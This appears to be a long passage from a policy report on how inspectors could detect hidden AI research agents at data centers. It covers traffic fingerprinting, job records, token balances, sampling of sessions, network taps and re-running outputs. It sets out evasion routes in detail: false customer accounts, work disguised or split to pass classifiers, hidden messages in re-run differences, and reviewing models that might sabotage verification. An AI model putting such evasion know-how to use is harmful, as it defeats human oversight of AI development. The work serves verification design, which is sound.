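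Agents leave further patterns, because each tool call causes a pause and then a burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on counts of packets and bytes in short slices of time. It was 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents a user was talking to, and 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing. Performance fell somewhat when the traffic included agents that were not in the training data.

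*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) tested whether traffic reveals which of ten tasks a team of agents is working on. The tasks included research, coding, fixing bugs and analyzing contracts. A random forest identified the task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic with the model, and 66.5% to 78% of the time from one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organized. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the teams in the test data were organized differently from those in the training data. An operator that changed how its agents work together might cause a similar drop without intending to.

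In the same study, Pouryousef and colleagues identified, with about 96% accuracy, which of ten models was answering, even for two models built on the same base. This is relevant to a waiting period because the structural test in *Wave* cannot separate an old model from a version with further training. However, the researchers had recordings of every model that could appear, so an inspector would also need recordings of the operator's unreleased model. In a separate test, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

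The closest evidence on an agent's purpose comes from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks in five areas and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods. The best identified the area correctly 72.7% of the time. Across all methods, 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were mistaken for general question answering, because both consist of searching, reasoning and writing an answer.

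Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect agents misused for cyberattacks. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4% accurate. Four methods caught nearly all attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code, since writing it looks much like ordinary programming. Some other methods did fairly well on both. Writing code to improve an AI model should be at least as hard to tell from ordinary programming, though none of these studies tested it.

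The sites an agent visits can reveal more than the shape of its traffic. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to research each question. They used a language model to reconstruct the agents' prompts from only the sites visited and the timing. By their own measure, the reconstructed prompts matched over 73% of the originals' function and subject matter. Decoy searches and restrictions on which sites the agent could visit made the reconstruction 29% less effective on average. An agent doing AI research could be identified in a similar way if it fetched papers and datasets from outside the data center, but an operator could avoid this by keeping copies on site.

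### Research traffic that looks like customer traffic

An operator could run its agent software on rented computers elsewhere and send the requests through the public entrance with ordinary customer accounts. Every flow record would then be accurate, but the traffic would look like an outside user's. No published study appears to have tested how often an inspector would notice this.

The delay and extra traffic would be small. An extra tenth of a second per model call would have added only 14 minutes to the Athanor experiment. Even if its agents had resent everything they read from the cache, that would have come to about 20 gigabytes, or an average of 54 kilobytes a second.

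The rented computers would still have to start experiments somewhere. If the inspector also had flow records from the operator's experiment cluster, they could spot an address that used a customer account at one site and launched jobs at the other. The operator could avoid this overlap by routing the traffic through other computers, and legitimate customers who rent chips from the operator would produce the same overlap.

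Padding has had more testing, but only as a defense against inferring topics. Nobody appears to have tested it against a comparison of tokens with bytes, where the calculation above suggests it would be effective and add little overhead.

Even honest operators produce confusing records. Traffic from an employee who connects from home looks like customer traffic, while traffic from one who connects through the company's private network looks like internal use, even if the employee is only drafting a travel request. There appear to be no published error rates for this kind of confusion. To sort such cases, the inspector would have to find out who owns each account and who pays for it.

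## Reconciling job records and token counts with customer demand

Operators already record who owns each account and how much it uses, because they have to send bills and share out scarce chips. Most of these records come from two programs. The *cluster scheduler* assigns chips to jobs such as training runs and evaluations. The *serving gateway* receives requests for a model, checks each account's key, passes the request to a server and counts the tokens. With both sets of records, an inspector can trace which jobs belong together and check whether the tokens the chips produced match what customers requested and paid for.

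Nobody appears to have published a test of how well job records and token counts separate research agents from customers' agents. The evidence consists of proposals, figures that AI companies have released about themselves, and arithmetic.

### What the records contain

| | Cluster scheduler | Serving gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Account, project and priority | Account key |
| What ran | Program and datasets | Model version |
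| When | Start and end of the job | Time of each request |
| How much | Number and type of chips | Tokens read, reused from the cache and written |
| Connections | The job or agent that launched it | The session it belongs to, if the agent software sends an identifier |

Dean and Larsen propose combining such records in one database that accounts for every chip-hour a company uses. The entry for each research job would point to the agent that started it and to any jobs and agents it started. Each entry for internal inference would point to the research jobs that the inference launched. For customers, the database would record the account key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the conversation is later used in training. It would also store the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

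Records of which model version each job uses can reveal a change that total chip use would hide. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI began requiring its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A meter on the whole cluster would barely have shown the change. An inspector enforcing a waiting period on a new model would need records of this kind, though OpenAI calculated these figures from its own logs.

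### Linking agents to the jobs they launch

An AI system inside a company can call other AI systems, change their code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk of such a system. A *job graph* maps these connections. Each session, job and model version is a point, with an arrow to whatever it launched or produced.

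The following entries are invented:

1. At 9:00, a staff account opens an agent session.
2. At 9:40, the session launches a training job on eight chips, which runs for three hours.
3. At 12:41, the finished job launches an evaluation of the new weights on one chip.
4. At 13:02, the session reads the scores and launches a second training job with one setting changed.
5. By Friday, the session has launched 30 training jobs, each followed by an evaluation.

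The coding session, small training jobs and short tests are each common at a company that adapts models for customers, but together they form a loop in which an agent trains a model, measures it and decides what to train next. The graph also shows the size of the project. In the Athanor experiment, the agents' model calls made up only about a tenth of the cost. An inspector who found those calls and followed the graph's arrows would find the work that made up the rest.

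A company-wide graph could also provide a figure that IFP wants companies to publish, the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The graph's arrows would give only an approximation, because an agent may launch an experiment that a researcher designed in detail.

A loop isn't proof of a violation, because a safety team's agent that trains small models to study deception would produce the same graph, as would a customer's agent that trains a fraud detector on rented chips. The inspector can learn more by following the arrows forward. If the experiments' results go into a model that the operator later sells, the loop was part of developing that model, but this may take months to become visible.

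The graph also depends on complete pointers. If an agent saves its program in a shared folder and an employee starts it by hand, the scheduler records a job launched by a person. The inspector could look for programs that match files an agent wrote, or for jobs that repeatedly start soon after an agent finishes. In a busy cluster, timing is weak evidence at first. If 20 unrelated training jobs start every hour at random times, the chance that at least one starts within a minute of a given moment is

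1 − e^(−20/60) ≈ 28%.

If the jobs are independent, the chance of ten such coincidences in a row is about three in a million. The jobs would not be independent if, for example, employees all started them after the same morning meeting.

Inspectors of large training runs face a related problem, since developers may split or modify their work to avoid regulation. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a way to detect this from what cloud companies can realistically observe. Applying it to research agents would be harder, because a useful research project may consist of small jobs from the start, whereas a split training run still needs a great deal of compute in total.

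### Balancing the token count

A job graph covers only recorded work. To look for inference that the operator left out of the records, the inspector can compare the number of tokens the site could produce with the numbers the gateway logged and the operator billed.

As an illustration, suppose the first hall has 10,000 chips, each of which can write 2,000 tokens a second while also reading the usual amount of input. In a day, the hall could produce

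10,000 × 2,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.73 trillion output tokens.

If 1% of that is unexplained, it amounts to 17.3 billion tokens a day, or 200,000 a second, which is enough for 4,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Real research agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments. If they wrote only 9% of the time, roughly the share the Athanor agents spent working, the same 1% would support about 44,000 agents.

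The full balance for such a hall might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Item | Billion output tokens a day, or the equivalent in chip time |
|---|---|
| Capacity at full speed | 1,728 |
| Idle chips and breakdowns | −350 |
| Customers who pay by the token | −800 |
| Subscribers and free users | −330 |
| Safety screening | −90 |
| Discarded drafts and failed requests | −60 |
| Declared internal use | −81 |
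| Remainder | 17 |

The gateway's log contains 1,361 billion tokens, the sum of every line except idle time and the remainder. Customers paid by the token for only 800 billion. The inspector needs other evidence for each of the other lines. Small errors in the larger lines can exceed the remainder. For example, if the chips were idle for 5% longer than the inspector estimated, the remainder would disappear.

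Capacity is an estimate, because a chip generates tokens more slowly when contexts are long, and its speed also depends on the model and the batch size. If the inspector knows the hall's average speed only to within 3%, the total is uncertain by about 52 billion tokens, enough for 12,000 of the agents that generate tokens without a break. The energy-based limit on hidden work has a similar weakness.

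Idle capacity includes spare chips for replacing broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In one of Dean and Larsen's example disclosures, it makes up 7% of a company's compute. Seven percent of the hall's capacity would support 28,000 agents generating text continuously, so the inspector needs to check the operator's figure, and power readings could help.

The inspector needs separate counts for cached input, new input and output. Mboizi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* that much of what agents consume is cached input, which takes far less computing than new text. In the developer sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, new text made up less than 1% of a typical call's input, so misstating the cached share by half a percentage point would change the count of new input by about two thirds.

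Free users leave no payments to check, and subscribers pay the same fee however much they use the model. Some of the tokens that servers generate never reach a customer. To save time, many servers have a small model guess the next few tokens and a large model check them, and they discard the wrong guesses. Users also stop answers halfway, and some services generate several answers and keep the best. Customers are often billed for reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its visible answer, without seeing the text. They can confirm the amount on the invoice but can't count those tokens independently.

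The operator knows most of these quantities precisely, but the inspector usually doesn't. An honest operator can reduce the remainder by explaining it, for instance by showing how often its large model rejects the small model's guesses, but a dishonest operator can exaggerate any of these figures by a few percent.

### Daily and weekly demand

Comparing token counts with customer demand hour by hour can reveal more than comparing daily totals. Customers send fewer requests at night, and offices send fewer at weekends. Suppose customers account for all 16 million tokens a second that the hall's chips produce in the afternoon, but only 8 million of the 14 million they produce at night. Something other than customers is then using 6 million tokens a second at night. If the operator has declared the hall for customer serving only, it has to explain what is using those tokens.

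The hourly balance needs a measure of what the chips produced that doesn't come from the gateway, such as power readings or the traffic leaving the servers. An inspector who has only the gateway's log can learn much less from the shape of customer demand, because agents have changed it. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers traffic on a service that passes requests to many companies' models. By November 2026, accounts used by agents sent 79% of the tokens there, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents can work at any hour, and customers on different continents sleep at different times, so a flat demand curve that might have looked suspicious in 2025 could now be normal.

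Demand is also growing too fast for an old baseline to be useful. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, an average increase of nearly 8% a week. At that rate, a four-week-old estimate of normal demand would be about a quarter too low. The inspector would do better to compare customer tokens with chip output from the same hour than with last month's customer tokens.

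Nobody appears to have published real demand data that labels research agents and customers separately, so it is unclear how much a research project would change the daily or weekly cycle. The operator could also avoid a nighttime gap by logging its agents as customers who work at night.

### How much inference companies use themselves

An inspector also needs to know how much internal use is normal. Published figures give some idea of the scale, but none shows what share of a company's inference goes to research agents.

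Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research and development includes training, so the research figure doesn't show how much was spent on agents.

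Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research as a whole used more than half of the company's compute, so if that week was typical, AI-driven research used between 6% and 12% of the total. Any such estimate depends heavily on whether it counts only the agents' own inference or also the experiments they launch. In the Athanor experiment, counting both would have given a total about 11 times as high.

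OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in money and time. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each one worked by a person in the research organization. At the Athanor experiment's price of $3.49 per chip-hour, $600 would rent about seven chips around the clock. The median researcher's agents probably used fewer, because customer prices normally include a profit.

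OpenAI's figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, and they count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers. They leave out the rollouts, evaluations and synthetic data that may use much more inference than the agents' own reasoning. They also go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use, valued at customer prices, had recently been growing at that rate. An allowance based on one quarter's use could be far too small for the next.

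Internal use also includes work other than research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and June 2026 the median user's output grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. More than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. An inspector who assumed that all coding on internal accounts was AI research would therefore misclassify many of those accounts.

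Heavy use of agents doesn't show that an account is internal. OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced 99.8% of the output tokens of the company's employees, but also 63% of those of outside organizations, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Each percentage is a share of that group's own Codex and ChatGPT use, so the figures can't be used to work out how OpenAI's inference divides between staff and customers.

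Companies choose most of what they publish. Kwon and Casper, who reviewed the rules as of January 2026, note that California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but have no independent way to verify them. IFP found in August that the law requires little disclosure of how companies divide their compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams. They could check the figures against logs, but those logs would still come from the company.

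### False customers

An operator can hide its research agents in the records by logging them as customers, and the token count will still balance. It could label an experiment as custom work for a client, or open accounts in the name of a subsidiary, a supplier or a friendly startup. The agents would use the public gateway, and the account holders would receive and pay invoices.

Paying costs the operator little. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the unexplained 1% in the example would cost the false customer about $173,000 a day, or $63 million a year. The operator could send that amount to its affiliate as an investment or a consulting fee and receive it back as revenue. It would lose only taxes, transaction costs, and the income it could have earned by serving real customers on the same chips.

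Dean and Larsen consider using outside compute and mislabeling capabilities research to be two of the most worrying ways around their scheme. They note that both can happen without deliberate deception. A research team under pressure to stay within its limit might sincerely describe a borderline project as safety work, or ask a partner company to run it. They therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither, which would make a false statement easier to punish.

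They also argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit its error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In the hall above, 6% of capacity would support 24,000 agents writing continuously. Six percent of Anthropic's compute is about the lower estimate for all of its AI-driven research in July. That error may be acceptable under a compute cap, but it is far too large for a waiting period on a new model.

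A cloud tenant has less room to falsify records because the cloud company knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long. The tenant can't hide chips by leaving them out of its own log. But the tenant usually runs its own scheduler and gateway on those chips, and the cloud company doesn't see which of the tenant's accounts used them.

To falsify its records, an operator that controls the site has to invent a history that is consistent across the scheduler, gateway, invoices and bank account. The inspector can make later changes harder by having the operator send a digital fingerprint of its logs every hour. If someone altered an old entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint, but they would still match if the entry was false from the start.

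### Evidence from outside the operator

An inspector could check payments, because banks and customers keep their own records of them. The inspector could trace where a large customer's money comes from, and ask whether a company with six employees has any reason to buy $63 million of tokens a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists financial audits among the methods that could support an account of a site's compute, but rates them less robust than its main layers of verification.

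Payments are also hard to convert into tokens. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The company doesn't disclose how much it earns through each marketplace or how much it pays them. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. An inspector who divided OpenAI's revenue from these sales before 2026 by the list price would therefore miss four fifths of the tokens.

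The marketplaces keep separate customer records, which could confirm the operator's totals without naming anyone. But Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the firms distributing Anthropic's models also finance the company and sell it computing power, so an inspector should not treat their records as completely independent evidence.

An inspector could ask customers to confirm their own use, for example whether they used about two billion tokens in March, much as financial auditors already write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe. This would catch an operator that hid its own agents' use by inflating a real customer's account, but a false customer would confirm the false figure. For suspicious accounts, the inspector would have to look for signs of an independent business, such as its own staff, products and users.

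Checking every account would be impossible, but a random sample can be effective if accounts that use more tokens are more likely to be in it. Let *f* be the share of tokens that belongs to false accounts, *d* the chance that the inspector recognizes a false account on examining it, and *n* the number of random picks. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ.

If false accounts use 1% of the tokens and the inspector always recognizes them, 300 picks give a 95% chance of catching one. If the inspector recognizes only half of them, it takes about 600 picks. Picking accounts without regard to size would be much less effective, since a few large false accounts could be lost among millions of small real ones. If the operator spread its agents over many accounts, the chance of picking a false one would stay the same as long as their total token use did, but each account might be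 harder to recognize.

Dean and Larsen suggest something similar for internal projects. Every two weeks, a company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it doesn't count as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include a mislabeled project 96% of the time. If only 1% were mislabeled, the chance would be 26% for each sample, but above 99% over a year. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeling from the company's own description.

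All of these checks reveal information about people who have broken no rule. Payment records show which companies depend on the operator and how much they spend, and competitors would like to know both. An account check can reveal that a law firm or a hospital is using AI, even if the inspector never reads a request. Sampling in proportion to tokens concentrates this loss of privacy on the largest customers. The operator could limit it by replacing names with codes in the full records and disclosing names only for sampled accounts. With 300 picks among a million accounts, at least 99.97% of the accounts would remain anonymous. An independent auditor could hold the names and give the inspector only the result of each check, but rival states might struggle to agree on an auditor.

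Outside evidence is least useful when the customer is real and does AI research. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A smaller company might buy tokens with its own money, use them to run research agents, and license its discoveries to the operator. The payments would be genuine, the customer would truthfully confirm its use, and the account would pass a check, but the research would improve the operator's next model. The license agreement would be better evidence of this link than the token count.

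## Sampling prompts and outputs when outside signals cannot decide

An operator's research agent and a customer's coding agent can produce the same power readings, similar traffic and equally convincing invoices. When these outside signals can't distinguish the two, an inspector can still examine a random sample of the model's prompts and outputs.

In the earlier example of the two engineers, the bank and the operator both wanted a faster version of the same slow program. Its purpose isn't clear from the program alone, but it might be from the rest of the session. The bank's agent would open files about card payments, while the operator's agent would open training data, compare the scores of earlier models and save its results for the team building the next one. Anyone who saw a whole session from the Athanor experiment would recognize it as AI research, but a single one of its 8,243 model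 calls might contain only a corrected line of code.

Sampled prompts and outputs are better evidence of what an agent did than of whom it worked for, so if the rule exempts customers who adapt models for their own use, the inspector still has to find out who is behind the account.

### The case for monitoring inference

Scher proposes applying classifiers to the prompts, tool use and outputs of all inference. If a site runs a model capable of forbidden research, someone has to make sure that nobody uses it for that. Scher counts this monitoring, along with automated code review, among the best methods for organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Software would screen the content and refer cases to people only when necessary.

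Many AI companies already run classifiers on their traffic to find prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy. But users, or the models themselves, could disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as jailbreaks get harmful requests past existing filters. The operator would also have to prove to an outsider that the monitoring is complete, which Scher expects to be much harder than adding a category. Inference needs so few chips that an inspector could be confident only if the monitoring covered virtually every relevant cluster.

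An operator could cheat by tampering with its own classifier, so the inspector needs an independent check. The inspector can draw sessions at random and run a separate classifier on the prompts, tool calls and outputs. That classifier clears most sessions, a human reviewer examines the doubtful ones, and everyone else learns only the verdict.

### How many sessions to draw

The formula for sampling accounts also applies to sessions. If a share *p* of all sessions belongs to research agents, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them takes

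n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. If the classifier recognizes only half of the research sessions it reads, p/2 takes the place of p.

| Share of research sessions | Draws needed to include one | Draws needed if the classifier misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The number of draws needed hardly depends on the size of the site. About 3,000 are enough for a share of 0.1%, whether the site handles a million sessions or a billion.

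The number of sessions an inspector must read depends on what counts as a session. The four Athanor agents worked for 104 hours, so the whole project might appear in the records as four sessions. If the site handled a million sessions in that time, the inspector would have to read more than half of them for a 95% chance of finding one of the four. Because research sessions can be very long, the inspector could read far fewer by making each session's chance of selection proportional to its token count. The Athanor agents read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache. If the other sessions averaged 100,000 tokens each, those four would account for about 4% of all tokens, and about 70 draws would give the same 95% chance.

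Users whose account and job records look suspicious can be sampled more often. Some of the sampling should remain purely random, because an operator that knows which records look suspicious can avoid creating them.

### Mistakes and disguises

Scher gives no error rates for a classifier that looks for AI research, so the following rates are invented. The classifier recognizes 90% of research sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a sample of 3,000 sessions, three of them research, it would flag about 33, of which 30 would be false alarms. Reviewers could check 33 sessions, but they would need excerpts or summaries because the median agent call in the SemiAnalysis recordings contained 142,000 tokens, as much text as a long novel. In a million sessions, the same classifier would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms.

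Those false alarms would fall mostly on customers who train or test models for their own purposes, and their number would depend on how common such work is. OpenRouter's figures on agents and OpenAI's figures on departments don't show how common it is, but an inspector could estimate this by having people label a first random sample of sessions. If 60 of 3,000 sessions turned out to involve machine learning, the true share would probably lie between 1.5% and 2.5%. A classifier tested on ordinary conversations could look far more accurate than it would be on these customers' sessions, so its tests should include plenty of them.

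A dishonest operator could describe its research as something else, or divide it into tasks that each look like routine programming. Tool calls and code help expose false descriptions, because what a program does doesn't depend on how the prompt describes it. To detect divided work, the inspector needs to read related sessions together, and may have to rely on job records to find them.

The classifier would probably be a language model, which brings further problems. Scher's discussion of automated code review warns that the reviewing models must be good at the task, resist jailbreaks and not try to sabotage the verification.

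### Recording fingerprints of the traffic

Even a perfect classifier would be useless if the operator could choose what it reads, because the operator could run research agents all day and then hand over only innocent conversations. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every line into the cluster to calculate hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the traffic.

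The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the text. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching text to a secure facility. If the operator can't produce the text, or its hash is different, the operator fails the check.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. A passive splitter, made of glass fiber with no electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspector. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has leaked nothing else. The device also overwrites parts of the traffic where the operator could hide messages, and sends the data on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries as little information as possible. When it needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

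Nobody has built this device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical line at a data center's edge carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of taps at the site boundary would be below 0.01% of the data center's cost. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention simpler prototypes of physical taps by Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026).

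The operator would need a lot of storage. Services that send an answer one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a site with 200,000 chips would produce up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 80 gigabytes a second,

or nearly 7 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues still consider the cost of storage negligible next to that of the data center.

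A tap at the edge of the site, like flow records, would miss an operator's agent whose tools are also on site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes tapping perimeters as small as a few hundred chips. The heavy traffic between chips that share a model would stay inside each perimeter, but requests from agent software elsewhere in the building would have to cross a tap. This makes the smaller perimeters much more useful than the site's edge for finding research agents.

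### Re-running the sample

A matching hash proves that the text was sent over the network, but not that the declared model generated it. To check that, a computer the inspector trusts can run the same model on the same input and compare the results.

The results often differ slightly even when everyone is honest. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total, and that order can depend on the type of chip and the other requests in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

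Their method works with the way models choose tokens. The model gives each possible next token a score, the server adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate

d = [s(v) + T × g(v)] − [s(o) + T × g(o)],

where *o* is the token the operator reported, *v* is the token that wins in the inspector's run, *s* is a token's score in that run, *g* is its noise, and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much the noise counts. If the two tokens are the same, d is 0. If rounding has tipped a close contest, d is small. A large d means that the reported token should not have won. The inspector averages d over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

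Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with about 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the researchers could tell almost perfectly when someone had replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the honest runs of the largest model came from two types of chip, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect the two smallest changes, one of which was a slightly higher temperature.

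The method requires no extra computation from the operator. The inspector can run the finished text through the model in one pass, as in prefill, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

Such a test could also help enforce a waiting period. An unreleased model passed off as an older one should be easier to detect than a compressed copy, which behaves much like the original. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested changed settings rather than newer models. The trusted computer would also need the declared model's weights, which are among the operator's most valuable secrets.

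Requiring exact matches would leave a cheater less room than accepting approximate ones. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes experiments with dozens of setups, in which nearly all results were identical to the last bit as long as the settings stayed the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce a graphics chip's rounding. It also reports that common serving programs don't need slower settings for this if the operator logs the right information.

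An exact re-run might even expose agents that the operator has added to a customer's batch without declaring them. In the experiments with dozens of setups, a re-run on identical hardware could detect a different batch size during decode but not during prefill.

### Work that never crosses a tap

The operator could hide messages in the small differences allowed between an original output and its re-run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tests a way to stop a thief from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. For one model, the method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three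 days.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false flags per million honestly generated tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that the earlier rule raised alarms on nearly every harmless stream of answers. The newer test combines evidence from whole answers and keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs. The running product that Kimpson and colleagues used for power readings has the same purpose.

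For inference verification to slow AI training substantially, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three alternative targets:

- tests of computing work or memory that account for more than 95% of the site's computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- re-runs that leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages

The last target is fifty times as strict as the 0.5% result, and the author knew of no prototype that met any of the three.

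Research agents may need stricter limits than these. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors can tolerate small leaks, because a few kilobits a second are useless for synchronized training. But one kilobit a second is about 11 megabytes a day, or roughly 2.4 million tokens of plain text. At that rate, agents whose experiments ran inside the same perimeter could send out a complete account of their findings. Even a much slower leak could matter, because a useful idea for a training method might fit on one page.

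Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps directly stop only the export of results from hidden work, not the work itself inside the cluster. They would combine the taps with other checks on how much the chips compute. Power readings and token counts could help, but both have large margins of error. Scher's problem of proving complete coverage therefore remains unsolved, even if every captured session passes the test.

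### Releasing only a verdict

Reading samples threatens the customers' privacy and the operator's trade secrets. Cankaya's working paper would keep the text inside the operator's building, in a sealed room with at least three computers. The operator trusts one of them, the inspector another, and a third party the last. A check would go as follows:

1. The inspector sends in a random selection of hashes over a one-way link.
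2. The operator supplies the matching text and the settings needed to re-run it.
3. Each computer confirms the hashes and re-runs the model. The hardware that does the heavy calculation never receives the operator's claimed result, so it can't simply copy it.
4. Each computer runs the classifier on the text.
5. If all the verdicts agree, the result leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy.

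If the text is harmless, the result only needs to contain the hashes the computers checked. For a suspected violation, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious text.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares re-running a computation with other ways to check it, such as using an enclave, a protected area in a chip that signs a report on the software it has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that each side can check this report before releasing any data. The operator could confirm that the classifier outputs only a verdict, and the inspector could confirm that nobody has replaced it.

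| Method | What the inspector has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running on several computers | At least one of the computers | Requires the model's weights in the sealed room |
| Enclave | The chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design | Rival states may not trust the manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and its implementation | Very slow for large models |

Enclaves are fast, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, so a small classifier might fit but a frontier model would not. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that cryptographic proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They propose checking a few randomly chosen steps of the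 calculation instead, which is faster but gives a statistical guarantee rather than a full proof.

If the inspector controls the program that produces the verdict, a dishonest inspector could write a "classifier" whose answers reveal the operator's code one bit at a time. Both sides would therefore want to approve the program in advance, but that lets the operator study it and look for disguises that get past it. Cankaya's partial answer is to make the operator keep the old text so that inspectors can examine it again with better software. A cheater would then have to anticipate what future classifiers will recognize.

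Long storage creates a privacy problem because some customers have agreements that forbid the operator to keep their conversations. The operator would have to renegotiate those agreements, or the inspector would have to accept a gap that research agents could use. Human review is also hard to reconcile with a verdict-only system, since someone has to read the text of doubtful cases. In the example of 3,000 draws from a million sessions, software would read 0.3% of the sessions and people about 0.003%. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring tools for surveillance or political repression, and even a small sample could be misused this way if the inspector could choose whose sessions to read.

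No one has put these parts together in a working data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the taps, the trusted clusters and the traffic-analysis software among the problems still to be solved. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center as a pilot.

### When models leave out their reasoning

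Much of the evidence about an agent's purpose is in the reasoning it writes before it acts. An agent might write that a cleaner data set should improve the next model's mathematics, and a classifier could recognize this as AI research before the agent launched anything. This evidence is missing if the agent decides what to do without writing out its reasoning.

A re-run can only confirm that the model produced the same short answer, and can't recover reasoning the model never wrote down. The inspector would still have the prompt, tool calls, code and results, and an agent can't launch an experiment without sending an instruction to a tool. For a long project, these records may be enough to identify the work as AI research. They are much less informative if the agent changes one number in an existing program without explanation, since a customer's agent might make the same change.

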